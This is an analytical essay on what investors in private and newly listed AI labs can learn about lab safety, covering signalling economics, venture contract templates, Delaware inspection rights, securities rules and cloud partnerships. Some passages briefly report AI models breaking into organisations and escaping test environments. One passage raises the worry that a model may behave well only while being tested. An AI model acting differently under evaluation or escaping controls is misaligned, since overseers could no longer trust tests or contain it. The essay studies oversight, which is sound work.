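Grossman's solution for claims that buyers cannot check is a warranty against something they can see, such as a car breaking down. If bad cars break down more often, a seller who refuses to offer a full warranty reveals that his car is bad. Founders could similarly promise to forfeit money if their lab causes a disaster. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 0.1% a year at a careful lab and 1% a year at a careless one, or about 1% and 9.6% over ten years. Careless founders gain 40 by passing as careful. To deter them, the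 forfeit would have to be about 418, more than four times the value of a careful lab. Few founders could pay that much, so the promise would deter few careless ones.

**A lab may not know how safe it is.** Milgrom mentioned the case in which buyers cannot verify how much the seller knows, but did not explore it. Suppose that proof is free and impossible to fake, but that a lab has conclusive evidence about its own safety only half the time. Careful labs with evidence publish it and sell for 100. The silent labs are all the careless ones plus half of the careful ones, so a third of them are careful and investors pay 73.3 for each. Careful founders therefore receive 86.7 on average, and careless founders 73.3. The difference of 13.3 is less than the 15 that care costs. Care is profitable only if a lab has such evidence at least 55% of the time.

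A lab may not know about its own safety incidents. Anthropic and Google each went months without knowing their models had broken into real organisations. A lab can also choose not to look for problems. If investors cannot see which tests the founders ran, careless founders lose nothing by skipping the ones they expect to fail, and can then truthfully say they have no bad results. An investor may therefore learn more from a complete list of the tests a lab ran than from selected results, and the list is usually safer to share.

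### Why a clean record reveals little

Labs that cannot prove they are careful can still point out that nothing terrible has happened. Milgrom defined good news as an observation that is more likely when the underlying quality is better, and one of his examples is a period in which a system does not fail. A clean record is therefore good news about a lab's care, but it may be very weak evidence.

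With the same chances of disaster, 0.1% and 1% a year, a careful lab gets through ten years without one 99% of the time, and a careless lab 90% of the time. If investors start out thinking a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten clean years raise their probability that it is careful to only 52%, and the price they will pay from 80 to 80.9. They would need about 243 clean years to be 90% sure. Even if founders could wait ten years to sell, a careful lab's better chance of a clean record would raise their sale price by only about 1.5 on average, a tenth of what care costs.

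AI labs' safety records are short and hard to interpret. Labs keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a year without incidents on one model is only indirect evidence about the next. Pooling many labs' records gives an investor more years of evidence, but that evidence is about labs in general rather than the one for sale.

Small incidents are more common than disasters, so in principle investors can learn from them faster. But a low count is good news about a lab, in Milgrom's sense, only if careful labs report fewer incidents than careless ones. Careful labs may report more because they search harder.

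### A grade that is sometimes wrong

Suppose an outside body grades labs as careful or careless. The grade is right with probability *q* for both kinds of lab, and investors initially think a lab is equally likely to be either. Without a grade, they would pay 80.

After a good grade, investors believe that the lab is careful with probability *q*, so they pay 60 + 40*q*. After a bad grade they pay 100 − 40*q*. The gap between the two prices is 40(2*q* − 1). Careful founders get the good grade with probability *q* and careless founders with probability 1 − *q*, so care raises the chance of a good grade by 2*q* − 1. Multiplying the two gives the average price advantage of a careful lab:

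40(2*q* − 1)²

The square is there because errors hurt careful founders twice. These founders sometimes get a bad grade they don't deserve, and when they get a good one, investors discount it because some careless labs get good grades too.

| Chance the grade is right | Price after a good grade | Price after a bad grade | Average advantage of a careful lab | Left after paying 15 for care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
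| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 0 | −15 |
| 0.7 | 88 | 72 | 6.4 | −8.6 |
| 0.81 | 92.4 | 67.6 | 15.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 96 | 64 | 25.6 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 25 |

Founders profit from being careful only if the grade is right more than about 81% of the time. A grade that is right 70% of the time is still useful to investors, who can pay 72 for one lab and 88 for another instead of 80 for both, but it doesn't give founders enough reason to be careful. A scorecard could therefore inform investors for years without changing how any lab behaves.

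Several mediocre grades can be as informative as one good one if their errors are independent. Three graders who are each right 70% of the time would together give careful founders an advantage of 14.8, just short of the cost, and four would give 17.9. But graders who read the same public documents will tend to make the same mistakes, so four of them may be little more informative than one.

What a grade measures also matters. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market in which consumers choose between good AI systems and lemons. Some lemons are less accurate than the good systems, while others are just as accurate but worse in another respect. The paper concludes that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if labels showing low accuracy reliably flag lemons. An accuracy label does not help buyers avoid lemons that are accurate. A safety grade based on how much a lab publishes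 has the same weakness, because a careless lab may publish as much as a careful one. The simulation is close to this problem, but it models consumers choosing a product, not investors pricing a company.

### When the harm falls on other people

In the example so far, shareholders bear the full cost of carelessness, which is why a careless lab is worth 40 less than a careful one. Suppose that 30 of that 40 falls on outsiders, such as the owners of hacked computers, who cannot recover their losses from the lab. Carelessness now costs shareholders only 10, so a careless lab is worth 90 to them and a careful one is still worth 100. Careful founders have 85 left after paying for care, and careless founders have 90.

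Even if investors can see exactly which labs are careful and will pay 10 more for them, founders will not spend 15 on care. That care would prevent 40 of harm, but the people who would benefit most are not party to the sale. This case counts against the hope that mandatory disclosure to investors will also protect the public.

For care to be profitable, shareholders must bear at least 15 of the 40 even if they can see everything. If all they have is a grade that is right 90% of the time, they must bear at least 23.4. A lab that would take care despite either poor information or harm to outsiders alone may therefore be careless when it faces both.

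A law that made labs pay for all the harm they cause would put the full 40 back on shareholders, and information would matter again. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies what companies in AI supply chains gain from investing in safety. Much as liability law would, it assumes that companies pay the costs of unsafe AI after the harm occurs. It uses an abstract notion of safety and notes that real deployments need ways to measure risk. Liability also stops working when the harm exceeds what a lab can pay, because the lab goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose no more than their shares.

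### What the example leaves out

These numbers are made up, and how accurate the grade must be depends on them. If care cost 5, a grade that was right 68% of the time would be enough. If it cost 30, the grade would have to be right 93% of the time, and above 40 no grade could make care profitable. Nobody outside the labs knows the real figures. The cost probably rises when rivals are close behind, because a delayed release then loses more customers.

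The assumption of even odds is also convenient. If investors are 90% sure that labs are careful, a grade that is right 90% of the time gives careful founders an advantage of only 15.6, because investors attribute half of the bad grades to error. At 95% sure, the advantage is 10.1, and care no longer pays. The reward for care therefore shrinks as more labs become careful and investors come to trust them, and with this grade it no longer covers the cost of care once about 91% of labs are careful. If investors instead believe that fewer than about 9% of labs are careful, they attribute most good grades to error, and the market can stay stuck at 60.

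The example also assumes that nobody can fool the grader. If careless founders could spend 5 on impressing the grader and get a good grade as often as careful founders, the grade would carry no information. This is a serious worry for AI, because a model may behave well only while somebody is testing it.

The example is too gloomy because it leaves some things out. Its founders sell once and leave, while real labs raise money many times and can lose their reputation over things investors eventually find out. Care may also make a product better, in which case customers pay for some of it. And founders may care about safety for its own sake. When outsiders bear most of the harm, founders who would give up more than 5 to avoid hurting other people will be careful whatever investors know. Investors who share those values would then want to know who the founders are and whether they will stay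 in charge, which is a different kind of information from a test result.

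## What investors in private labs are entitled to see

A contract mainly determines what investors in a private lab may see. Venture funds usually sign one called an investors' rights agreement. The common template is the *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for US venture funds. Lawyers fill in the blanks, choose among optional passages in square brackets and negotiate the rest. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* calls the forms "industry-embraced", but not all early-stage deals use them, according to *Confidentiality Is Key in Stockholder Information Rights*, a guide from the law firm Stradley Ronon. A lab that raises billions will negotiate its own version, though the template still shows what investors get when neither side asks for anything unusual.

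### Accounts and budgets

Most of the information goes only to a "major investor", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, holds at least a certain number of shares. The template leaves the number blank. NVCA advises setting it high enough to avoid burdening the company, but low enough that investors who really need information will get it. A major investor receives the following.

| What the company must supply | When |
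| --- | --- |
| Annual accounts, with an optional requirement that outside accountants audit them | Within 180 days of the end of the year |
| Quarterly accounts, unaudited | Within 45 days of the end of the quarter |
| A count of all shares, options and convertible securities | Within 45 days of the end of the quarter |
| Monthly accounts (optional) | Within 30 days of the end of the month |
| The annual budget, once the board has approved it | As soon as practicable |

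Smaller investors get only the share count, and only if they ask.

Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, another law firm's guide, explains that such rights let investors assess the progress of their investment and offer guidance. These documents could also include information about safety incidentally. A company prepares its budget together with a business plan, which might contain a line for safety staff or a date for the next model. One optional passage also requires the company to explain any material difference between its results and its budget. A lab that held back a model and missed its revenue target might have to mention the delay in that explanation, which could arrive up to six months after the year ended.

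But none of the information clauses mentions safety tests, incidents or objections from staff. A lab could meet every deadline in the table without telling investors that one of its models was breaking into other companies' computers.

### Inspection

A major investor may also visit the company, examine its "books of account and records" and discuss its affairs with its officers. The investor pays its own costs and must be monitoring its investment or making a decision about it. This clause is the most likely to give an investor access to safety test results. "Records" could mean only accounting records, or records of any kind, including a test report. An investor can also plausibly connect the report to its investment, because a bad result may delay a product.

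The company can refuse on several grounds. It does not have to create new information or materials, so an investor cannot insist on a summary that the lab has not written. It can withhold anything whose disclosure would damage attorney-client privilege, which protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers. If lawyers directed an incident investigation, their report may be privileged, although the underlying test logs probably are not. The company can also withhold whatever it "reasonably and in good faith considers to be a trade secret or confidential information".

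Taken literally, this last exception covers almost everything an investor would want to inspect, since a company rarely keeps public documents in its private files. But the same agreement obliges investors to keep the company's confidential information secret, which would be pointless if they never received any, and Stradley Ronon reads the forms as giving significant investors broad access to it. An investor could therefore argue that the exception must be narrower than its wording suggests. That argument is reasonable for most company records but weak for a report that describes how to get dangerous behaviour out of an unreleased model. The right to talk to officers is more useful to investors, because the head of safety can answer a question without handing over a document.

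### Board observers

Some investors negotiate the right to send an observer, who attends board meetings without a vote and receives the same papers as the directors. At a lab whose board reviews safety results, an observer would learn more than any other outside shareholder. The right belongs to a named investor and lapses if that investor's holding falls below an agreed size. The company can send the observer out of the room or withhold papers to protect legal privilege, trade secrets or highly confidential information, or to avoid competitive harm.

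The template's clause lets observers attend board meetings but does not mention board committees. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees decisions about safeguards, so an observer with the template's rights might see the committee's material only if someone passed it to the full board.

An investor with neither a director nor an observer on the board may still get board papers through a management rights letter. NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020) has an optional clause that requires the company to give such an investor's representative copies of board materials when it sends them to the directors. Venture funds that manage US pension money often ask for these letters, because pension rules favour funds that have some influence over the companies they invest in.

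A large investment does not guarantee a board seat or an observer. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and has neither, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. What cloud companies learn by running a lab's models is separate from their rights as investors.

### Who loses the rights

Under two optional passages in the template, competitors get neither the accounts nor the right of inspection. The template defines a competitor as anyone directly or indirectly engaged in the company's line of business, but it exempts financial firms that hold less than 20% of a rival and have no right to choose any of its directors. A fund that owns only 1% of a rival lab could therefore lose its rights if it can choose one of the rival's directors. NVCA notes that large venture funds usually expect the agreement to exempt them by name, and it advises caution about strategic investors who may be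 competitors.

The US government can review foreign stakes on security grounds through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Even a small stake can become subject to review if it comes with a right to send an observer or to see important non-public technical information. An optional clause therefore bars foreign investors from receiving such information. NVCA concedes that it may be unclear what counts, and suggests that some companies simply limit foreign investors to financial information. In its notes on the management rights letter, it warns that foreign investors will dislike this limit. A foreign sovereign fund such as Singapore's GIC might have to choose between seeing a lab's test results and avoiding a government review.

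Public bodies may be denied information because they would have to share it. A major investor can let its own backers buy some of the new shares the company offers it. Under an optional passage, a backer that buys this way does not get the company accounts or inspection rights that a major investor gets if it is subject to freedom of information law, as many state pension funds are.

### What an investor may do with what it learns

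Investors must keep confidential information secret and may use it only to monitor their investment or make decisions about it. They can share it with their lawyers and consultants, so a fund could hire a specialist to read a test report. They can also share it with their own partners and with someone who wants to buy their shares, if the buyer accepts the same duty.

The agreement's exceptions do not include danger to other people. A fund that learned of a serious flaw in a lab's safeguards could sell its shares or complain to management, but it would break the contract by warning the public unless a law required disclosure. US rules protect people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, but a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation.

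### When the rights end

The rights to accounts, inspection and board papers end just before a stock market listing is complete. NVCA explains that the company must then limit what it tells these investors to what it files with the SEC. A company may stop supplying accounts earlier, from 30 to 60 days before it expects to file its registration statement, if it reasonably concludes that SEC rules require this. A company that filed publicly on 26 October 2026, as Anthropic did, could have done so as early as 27 August.

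Other investors can also take the rights away. Under the template's opening passages, investors who hold enough of the shares can replace an earlier agreement for everybody. Something similar happened at Palantir, a data-analysis company, when it was still private. After KT4 Partners, a shareholder, asked for information under an investors' rights agreement, Palantir and a majority of the other holders amended the agreement, removing most of KT4's rights. KT4 had to go to court and rely on a Delaware statute.

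### Delaware's section 220

That statute, section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, lets stockholders inspect a corporation's books and records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as stockholders. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the stockholder has some credible evidence of it. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations.

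In the best-known use of section 220 in a safety case, a shareholder obtained the board records of Blue Bell Creameries after a 2015 listeria outbreak killed three people who had eaten the company's ice cream. The records showed no sign of regular discussion of food safety, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors to proceed, partly on that evidence. A shareholder could try the same against an AI lab whose board minutes never mentioned dangerous-capability tests, even if the minutes contained no secrets.

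Since March 2025, Delaware law has limited most requests to a list of formal records, including minutes of board and committee meetings, papers given to directors in connection with actions they took, annual financial statements and communications sent to all stockholders. The stockholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. Before the change, the Delaware Supreme Court ordered Palantir to hand over emails because the company had conducted the relevant business informally. A court can still order substitutes if a company has no minutes. It can order other records only if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary.

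Shareholders can get a safety report much more easily if the directors received it before acting. If a lab's board approved a release after reading a test report, the report is probably among the records shareholders can inspect. It probably isn't if management approved the release and the board only heard about the release afterwards. In either case, shareholders usually couldn't get messages in which a safety researcher objected to the release. A lab that wanted to keep a result from its shareholders would have a reason to keep it from its directors, but the Blue Bell case gives directors a reason to insist on seeing it.

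Most venture investors cannot use section 220 before a listing because the NVCA template has them waive it. NVCA reasons that major investors already have inspection rights and that smaller ones mainly need to know how much of the company they own. It revised its note on the waiver in October 2025 and warns that a waiver written only into a company's charter or bylaws will not work. The waiver ends when the company lists, so investors regain their statutory right of inspection at about the time they lose their contractual one.

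### The antifraud rule

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, applies to private share sales as well as public ones. It forbids anyone to make a false statement of material fact in connection with a purchase or sale, or to leave out a material fact needed to keep other statements from being misleading.

Rule 10b-5, the main US securities fraud rule, does not require a seller to volunteer everything important. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions from half-truths and held that private plaintiffs cannot sue over a pure omission under the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. Suppose a lab knows that its model broke into a hospital's computers during a test. If it sells shares without discussing incidents, the silence probably does not breach that part of the rule. If it tells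 buyers that its test environments have never failed, it has made a false statement. If it says only that it "investigates every incident", a court would have to decide whether buyers would take this to mean that nothing serious had happened.

An honest mistake is not fraud either, because an investor must show that the seller knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Anthropic would not have broken the rule if it had told a buyer in June 2026, before it knew of the break-ins, that Claude had attacked nobody. Companies also often ask buyers to confirm in writing that they relied only on the promises in the contract, which makes it harder to sue over something an officer said in a meeting.

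The rule may encourage silence, because a company that doesn't discuss safety hasn't made a misleading statement about it. Contractual promises avoid some of these problems. Another NVCA form, the stock purchase agreement, contains statements that the company makes about itself when it sells the shares. A buyer could ask the lab to state there that it knows of no model that has escaped its controls, other than those it lists. If the statement were false, the buyer could sue for breach of contract, normally without having to prove intent.

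### What the labs' own documents add

Anthropic made its investors' rights agreement public when it filed for a listing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreement is among the 33 exhibits that accompanied the prospectus. If the agreement's information clauses follow the template, they were due to end at the listing, soon after outsiders could first read them.

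Several of the other exhibits have large gaps. US rules let a company black out terms that it treats as private or confidential and that are not material. Anthropic withheld terms including the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the price of each unit of computing capacity. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the exact targets behind that much money can count as immaterial, a lab could probably say the same of many individual test results.

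Some people who believed they owned part of Anthropic may have had no rights. The company warned that any transfer of its stock without its board's approval was void, and named eight firms whose sales it did not recognise, according to *Anthropic's Warning to "Investors"*, an article in the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. Many small buyers had invested through special purpose vehicles, companies set up to pool money and hold a single investment. Even when a vehicle's shares are valid, its members own part of the vehicle rather than the lab, and they depend on its manager to ask the lab questions and pass on the answers.

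OpenAI used to take outside money through a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, LLC, and told investors that it would be wise to view any investment in it "in the spirit of a donation". It warned that they might lose everything and that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. The warning made it hard for investors to complain later that OpenAI had put safety ahead of returns, but it gave them no way to find out whether it had. Section 220 does not cover limited liability companies, and Delaware lets their founding agreements restrict what members can see. OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, which brought it under section 220, although its stockholders may have waived their inspection rights.

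OpenAI told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose this access if they made non-passive investments in its competitors, according to a statement that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave to the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. A non-passive investment is, broadly, one that brings influence over the company, such as a board seat. The condition resembles the template's treatment of competitors, though how strict it is depends on which investments OpenAI counts as non-passive.

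Altman's statement is evidence that some OpenAI investors see more than the public. It does not show that they see anything about safety, since the confidential information could consist entirely of accounts and forecasts. The condition also affects who can compare labs. A fund with directors on the boards of two labs would be unusually able to judge which was more careful, but it would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information. A fund with small, passive stakes in both could keep its access, but might have little influence over either.

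### A fund asks for a test report

Suppose a fund owns 1% of a private lab worth $1.25 trillion, the valuation OpenAI is seeking. Its stake is worth $12.5 billion. That is a large holding for a venture fund. No venture firm owns more than 2% of Anthropic, and the company told investors it meant to keep them below that, according to one person interviewed for Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*. The fund hears that the lab has tested whether an unreleased model can help make biological weapons, and asks for the report. Its contract follows the NVCA template.

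The fund is almost certainly a major investor. The lab's lawyers would check whether the fund has a director at a rival and, if not, consider its request under the inspection clause. The fund has a proper reason for asking, because a bad result could delay the model and reduce the lab's revenue.

The lab's lawyers would then probably refuse to hand over the report. A court is unlikely to find the refusal unreasonable, because the report is confidential and parts of it might help somebody build a weapon. The fund might ask for a version without the dangerous details. If the lab has already written a short summary for its board, it cannot object that it would have to create a new document, but it can still claim that the summary is confidential. If no summary exists, the lab does not have to write one.

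A meeting with the lab's officers would be more promising. The fund could ask whether the test took place, whether the result crossed a threshold in the lab's safety framework, what the safety staff recommended and whether management followed the recommendation. The answers would not help an attacker much, so security is a weak reason to withhold them. A fund without biologists on its staff would also learn more from them than from the report.

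The fund's legal recourse for a false answer would depend on when it asked. If it was about to buy more shares, a deliberately false answer could be securities fraud. If the answer only persuaded it to keep the shares it had, it could not sue for damages under Rule 10b-5, because only buyers and sellers can. It also could not use section 220, because it waived its rights under that section when it signed the agreement.

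The fund could threaten to stop investing. Under the template, a major investor may buy enough of each new issue to maintain its percentage stake, so in a $20 billion round the fund could refuse to buy $200 million of shares. Refusing might hurt the fund more than the lab, because the lab could easily find another buyer and, under one optional passage, an investor that does not buy its full allocation loses the right to an allocation in later rounds.

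The fund had more bargaining power before it first invested, when it could have asked for a side letter, a separate agreement between a company and one investor. It could require the lab to tell the fund within, say, ten days whenever a model crosses a threshold in the safety framework or gets out of a test environment. Some investors may already have such letters, which companies do not normally publish. The lab would want the right to leave out technical details, and lawyers would probably insist that the duty end when the lab lists its shares.

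## What strategic investors see that financial investors do not

A cloud company that buys shares in a lab usually has other contracts with it too, such as renting it computers, selling its models to customers and sometimes licensing the technology behind them. Through these deals it learns things that a venture fund's information rights would not cover.

The best evidence on these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law. The agency ordered five companies to provide information on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The information only runs to September 2024, before the labs received most of the money now invested in them. Staff also redacted trade secrets, and they often describe a right as belonging to "at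 least one" partnership without naming it.

### Consultation, control and exclusivity

At least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. With such notice, an investor could learn before other shareholders that a release was coming or delayed. The public version does not define an important decision, so it is unclear whether releasing a model despite a bad test result would count.

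Investors can also gain control through board seats. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023. Microsoft took an observer seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis over Sam Altman's firing that November, and gave it up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, and that regular stakeholder meetings would ensure "stronger collaboration across safety and security". Outsiders don't know what Microsoft hears at those meetings.

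The exclusivity terms were mostly about sales. One lab effectively could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, which stopped it from keeping its best models for direct customers. To comply, the lab had to tell its partner what was coming and when, and the partner's engineers may have worked with the model before its public release.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships and decided that it could not investigate any of them as a merger. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic did too little business in the UK for Amazon's deal to qualify. That November it concluded that Google had not gained "material influence", the lowest level of control in UK merger law, over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not moved up to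 actual control. The CMA was asking who could steer the labs' commercial policy, so its decisions are little help on who can read the labs' test results, which an investor could do without any influence.

### Access by contract and access by working together

A cloud company has a contractual right to some of what it learns about a lab, and could sue if the lab withheld that information. It learns the rest because its engineers work alongside the lab's or because the lab's models run on its machines. The table sorts the FTC's findings and includes a judgement on whether each one bears on safety.

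| What the cloud company can learn | How it learns it | Does it concern safety? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models, source code and training methods | Licence | Indirectly: the company could run its own safety tests |
| Important decisions, in advance | Contract | Possibly, depending on the decision |
| The lab's revenue and customer numbers | Contract and regular meetings | No |
| How the lab tests and deploys its models | Contract, embedded engineers | Yes, in part |
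| How much computing the lab will need | Joint planning | Barely, though it hints at the size of the next model |
| Which models customers use, and how much | Hosting | Only if the host also looks for misuse |

Section 5.3 of the report, on access to sensitive technical and business information, lists the labs' models, their development methods, joint chip designs and suggestions for improving cloud products. It adds that at least one cloud company regularly received financial and strategic information. It does not list safety test results, incidents or objections from lab staff. But the staff who wrote the report were looking for threats to competition, so they had little reason to report on safety documents even if they saw some.

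A licence to a lab's model may be more useful to a safety-minded investor than any report. A company that holds the model can test it without relying on the lab for results, which the lab could refuse to give a fund. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have researchers who could do this well. Their tests would show what the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail, but not what the lab's own staff had recommended or whether managers had listened.

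One company told the FTC that embedded employees, who work inside the partner's teams, were "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. An embedded engineer might also hear that a model had misbehaved in training, or that colleagues thought a test had been rushed. No contract would list that information, and the engineer's confidentiality duties might keep it from the people who manage the investment. In a blog post about the study, FTC staff listed as an open question how cloud companies share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams.

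Hosting a model can reveal misuse. Microsoft advertises its own content filters on the OpenAI models it sells, so it should be able to see how often customers send requests that the filters block. This is useful evidence of how people try to abuse a model, and a fund has nothing like it. But most of what a host sees is commercial. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Sales through the three cloud companies' platforms made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

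### The joint safety board

As an investor, Microsoft once had a formal part in OpenAI's safety decisions through a joint Deployment Safety Board, set up to review AI systems before release. If the board had worked as intended, Microsoft's representatives would have seen safety evidence in time to act on it.

Before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, Microsoft tested a version of it on Bing users in India. According to Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper summarising a New Yorker investigation, the test bypassed the joint board, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in the tests but later confirmed it.

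For a time, Microsoft knew something about how OpenAI's model was being used that at least one OpenAI director did not. The joint board could review only what the two companies brought to it.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's readiness for advanced AI until 2024, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026) reports that she cited the Indian deployment as an example of OpenAI's shift from research to products. She left after OpenAI disbanded her team, so she may have been more critical than colleagues who stayed. Her account fits an earlier Wall Street Journal story about the wider Bing launch, relayed by Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. According to that story, OpenAI warned Microsoft of the risks of a search chatbot built on the unreleased GPT-4,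 and Microsoft went ahead with the launch.

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She testified that she did not think he was telling the truth. Harrison Dupré does not name the board, but the description fits the joint Deployment Safety Board. If it was that board, Microsoft's representatives may also have missed a review.

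OpenAI then built its own system. In December 2023 it announced its Safety Advisory Group and said its board could reverse executives' safety decisions (Reuters, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, 2023). In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent body overseeing the safety of model development and release (Reuters, *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body*, 2024). It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews anything, or whether Microsoft now receives safety findings another way.

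### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google have now

Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not find out why OpenAI's board fired Altman. In the week of the firing, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". He testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had repeatedly asked board members what had happened and had received no meaningful explanation, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*.

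Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025, when Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 27%. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (broadly, AI that matches people at most work), whichever came first. The research rights covered models meant only for internal use, which outsiders know least about. An amendment in April 2026 made the licence to models and products non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell through other clouds. These are rights to use technology, and neither company's public summary of the deal mentioned a right to see safety evaluations or hear about incidents.

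Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic but little formal say. After the listing, Amazon was due to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon has no director or observer on the board. Google had neither when court disclosures came out in early 2025, according to Allocations, a firm that sets up investment vehicles. The two companies therefore learn about Anthropic mainly through their commercial deals.

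Some of those deals release money in stages. Rijo found revenue targets tied to Google's funding and computing-capacity targets tied to Amazon's. Each company has to check the relevant figures to decide whether to pay. The targets Rijo describes are commercial, but a cloud company could also make a payment depend on a safety condition, such as an outside body confirming that the lab had followed its own safety framework.

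### Do strategic investors make better monitors?

Strategic investors know more than funds do and have staff who can understand what they learn. They also have a lot to lose. Asianet Newsable calculates that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion. If a model sold by a cloud company harms its customers, they will blame the cloud company as well as the lab. A cloud company that thinks a model is dangerous can also refuse to sell it, which would hurt a lab much more than a fund's complaint.

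Strategic investors' potential losses are smaller than their investments suggest, because labs spend much of the money on the investors' own services. Suppose a fund and a cloud company each put $10 billion into a lab. The lab then spends $8 billion with the cloud company on services that cost $5 billion to provide. If the lab collapses and its shares become worthless, the fund has lost $10 billion and the cloud company $7 billion. The cloud company also keeps the data centres. One cloud company noted in internal documents that it could resell or reuse the equipment if its partner ran out of money, and would at least recover its capital spending.

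The effect on their patience with delayed releases is less clear. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. A cloud company with guaranteed payments has less reason to push for a quick release than one that bills only for what the lab uses. But the cloud companies also take a fee on each sale of Claude, so they earn no fees from a model that Anthropic holds back. Hindustan Times reported that fees to Anthropic's sales partners, including the three cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

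Competition is a bigger problem because all three cloud companies sell their own models. The FTC found that one of them planned to train its models on its partner's outputs, and another company's documents described the risk that cloud companies would clone a lab's research. A lab that expects its partner to copy it has good reason to share as little as the contract allows. Regulators also discourage sharing, since the FTC treats access to development methods as a possible danger to competition, and a safety monitor would need much of the same access. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat under antitrust scrutiny, it also lost a chance to hear OpenAI's directors discuss safety.

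If Amazon has seen inside Anthropic and keeps buying shares, that is only weak evidence to other shareholders that nothing there is alarming, because a cloud company may buy shares to win the lab's business. One such company put a large cloud-spending commitment first in its list of reasons for a partnership.

A decision to sell a lab's model is equally hard to interpret. Microsoft began offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Foundry platform in September 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*. OpenAI had warned about the model's possible hacking capabilities a month earlier. An outsider cannot tell from the launch whether Microsoft tested the safeguards and found them sound or relied on OpenAI's word.

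On this evidence, strategic investors are better informed than funds but not clearly better monitors. The Indian test counts most against them because it is the clearest known case in which a strategic investor had a formal safety check available and went around it. But it is one case, from a time when Microsoft was racing to catch up with Google in search. If a cloud company quietly persuaded a lab to delay a model, the public would probably not find out.

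### What Regulation FD changes

Anthropic's listing brought it under Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000 to stop listed companies from tipping off favoured investors. The rule applies when a company, or someone speaking for it, gives material non-public information to brokers, investment advisers or fund managers, or to shareholders when the company could reasonably foresee that they would trade on it. The company must publish the information at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate, and normally within a day if it was accidental.

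Ordinary customers and suppliers are not on that list. If a Claude model fails in a worrying way on Google's chips, Anthropic can tell the Google engineers who need to fix it. But Google is also a large shareholder, as are several of Anthropic's other cloud and chip suppliers, so the rule could apply if Anthropic should expect the supplier to trade. That is unlikely while a lock-up agreement prevents the supplier from selling, and more plausible afterwards.

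An exception removes most of the difficulty by letting a company share material information privately with anyone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential. Commercial contracts between labs and cloud companies almost always include such a promise. Anthropic can therefore keep briefing its partners much as it did before the listing, though a recipient who traded on the information would risk breaking insider-trading law.

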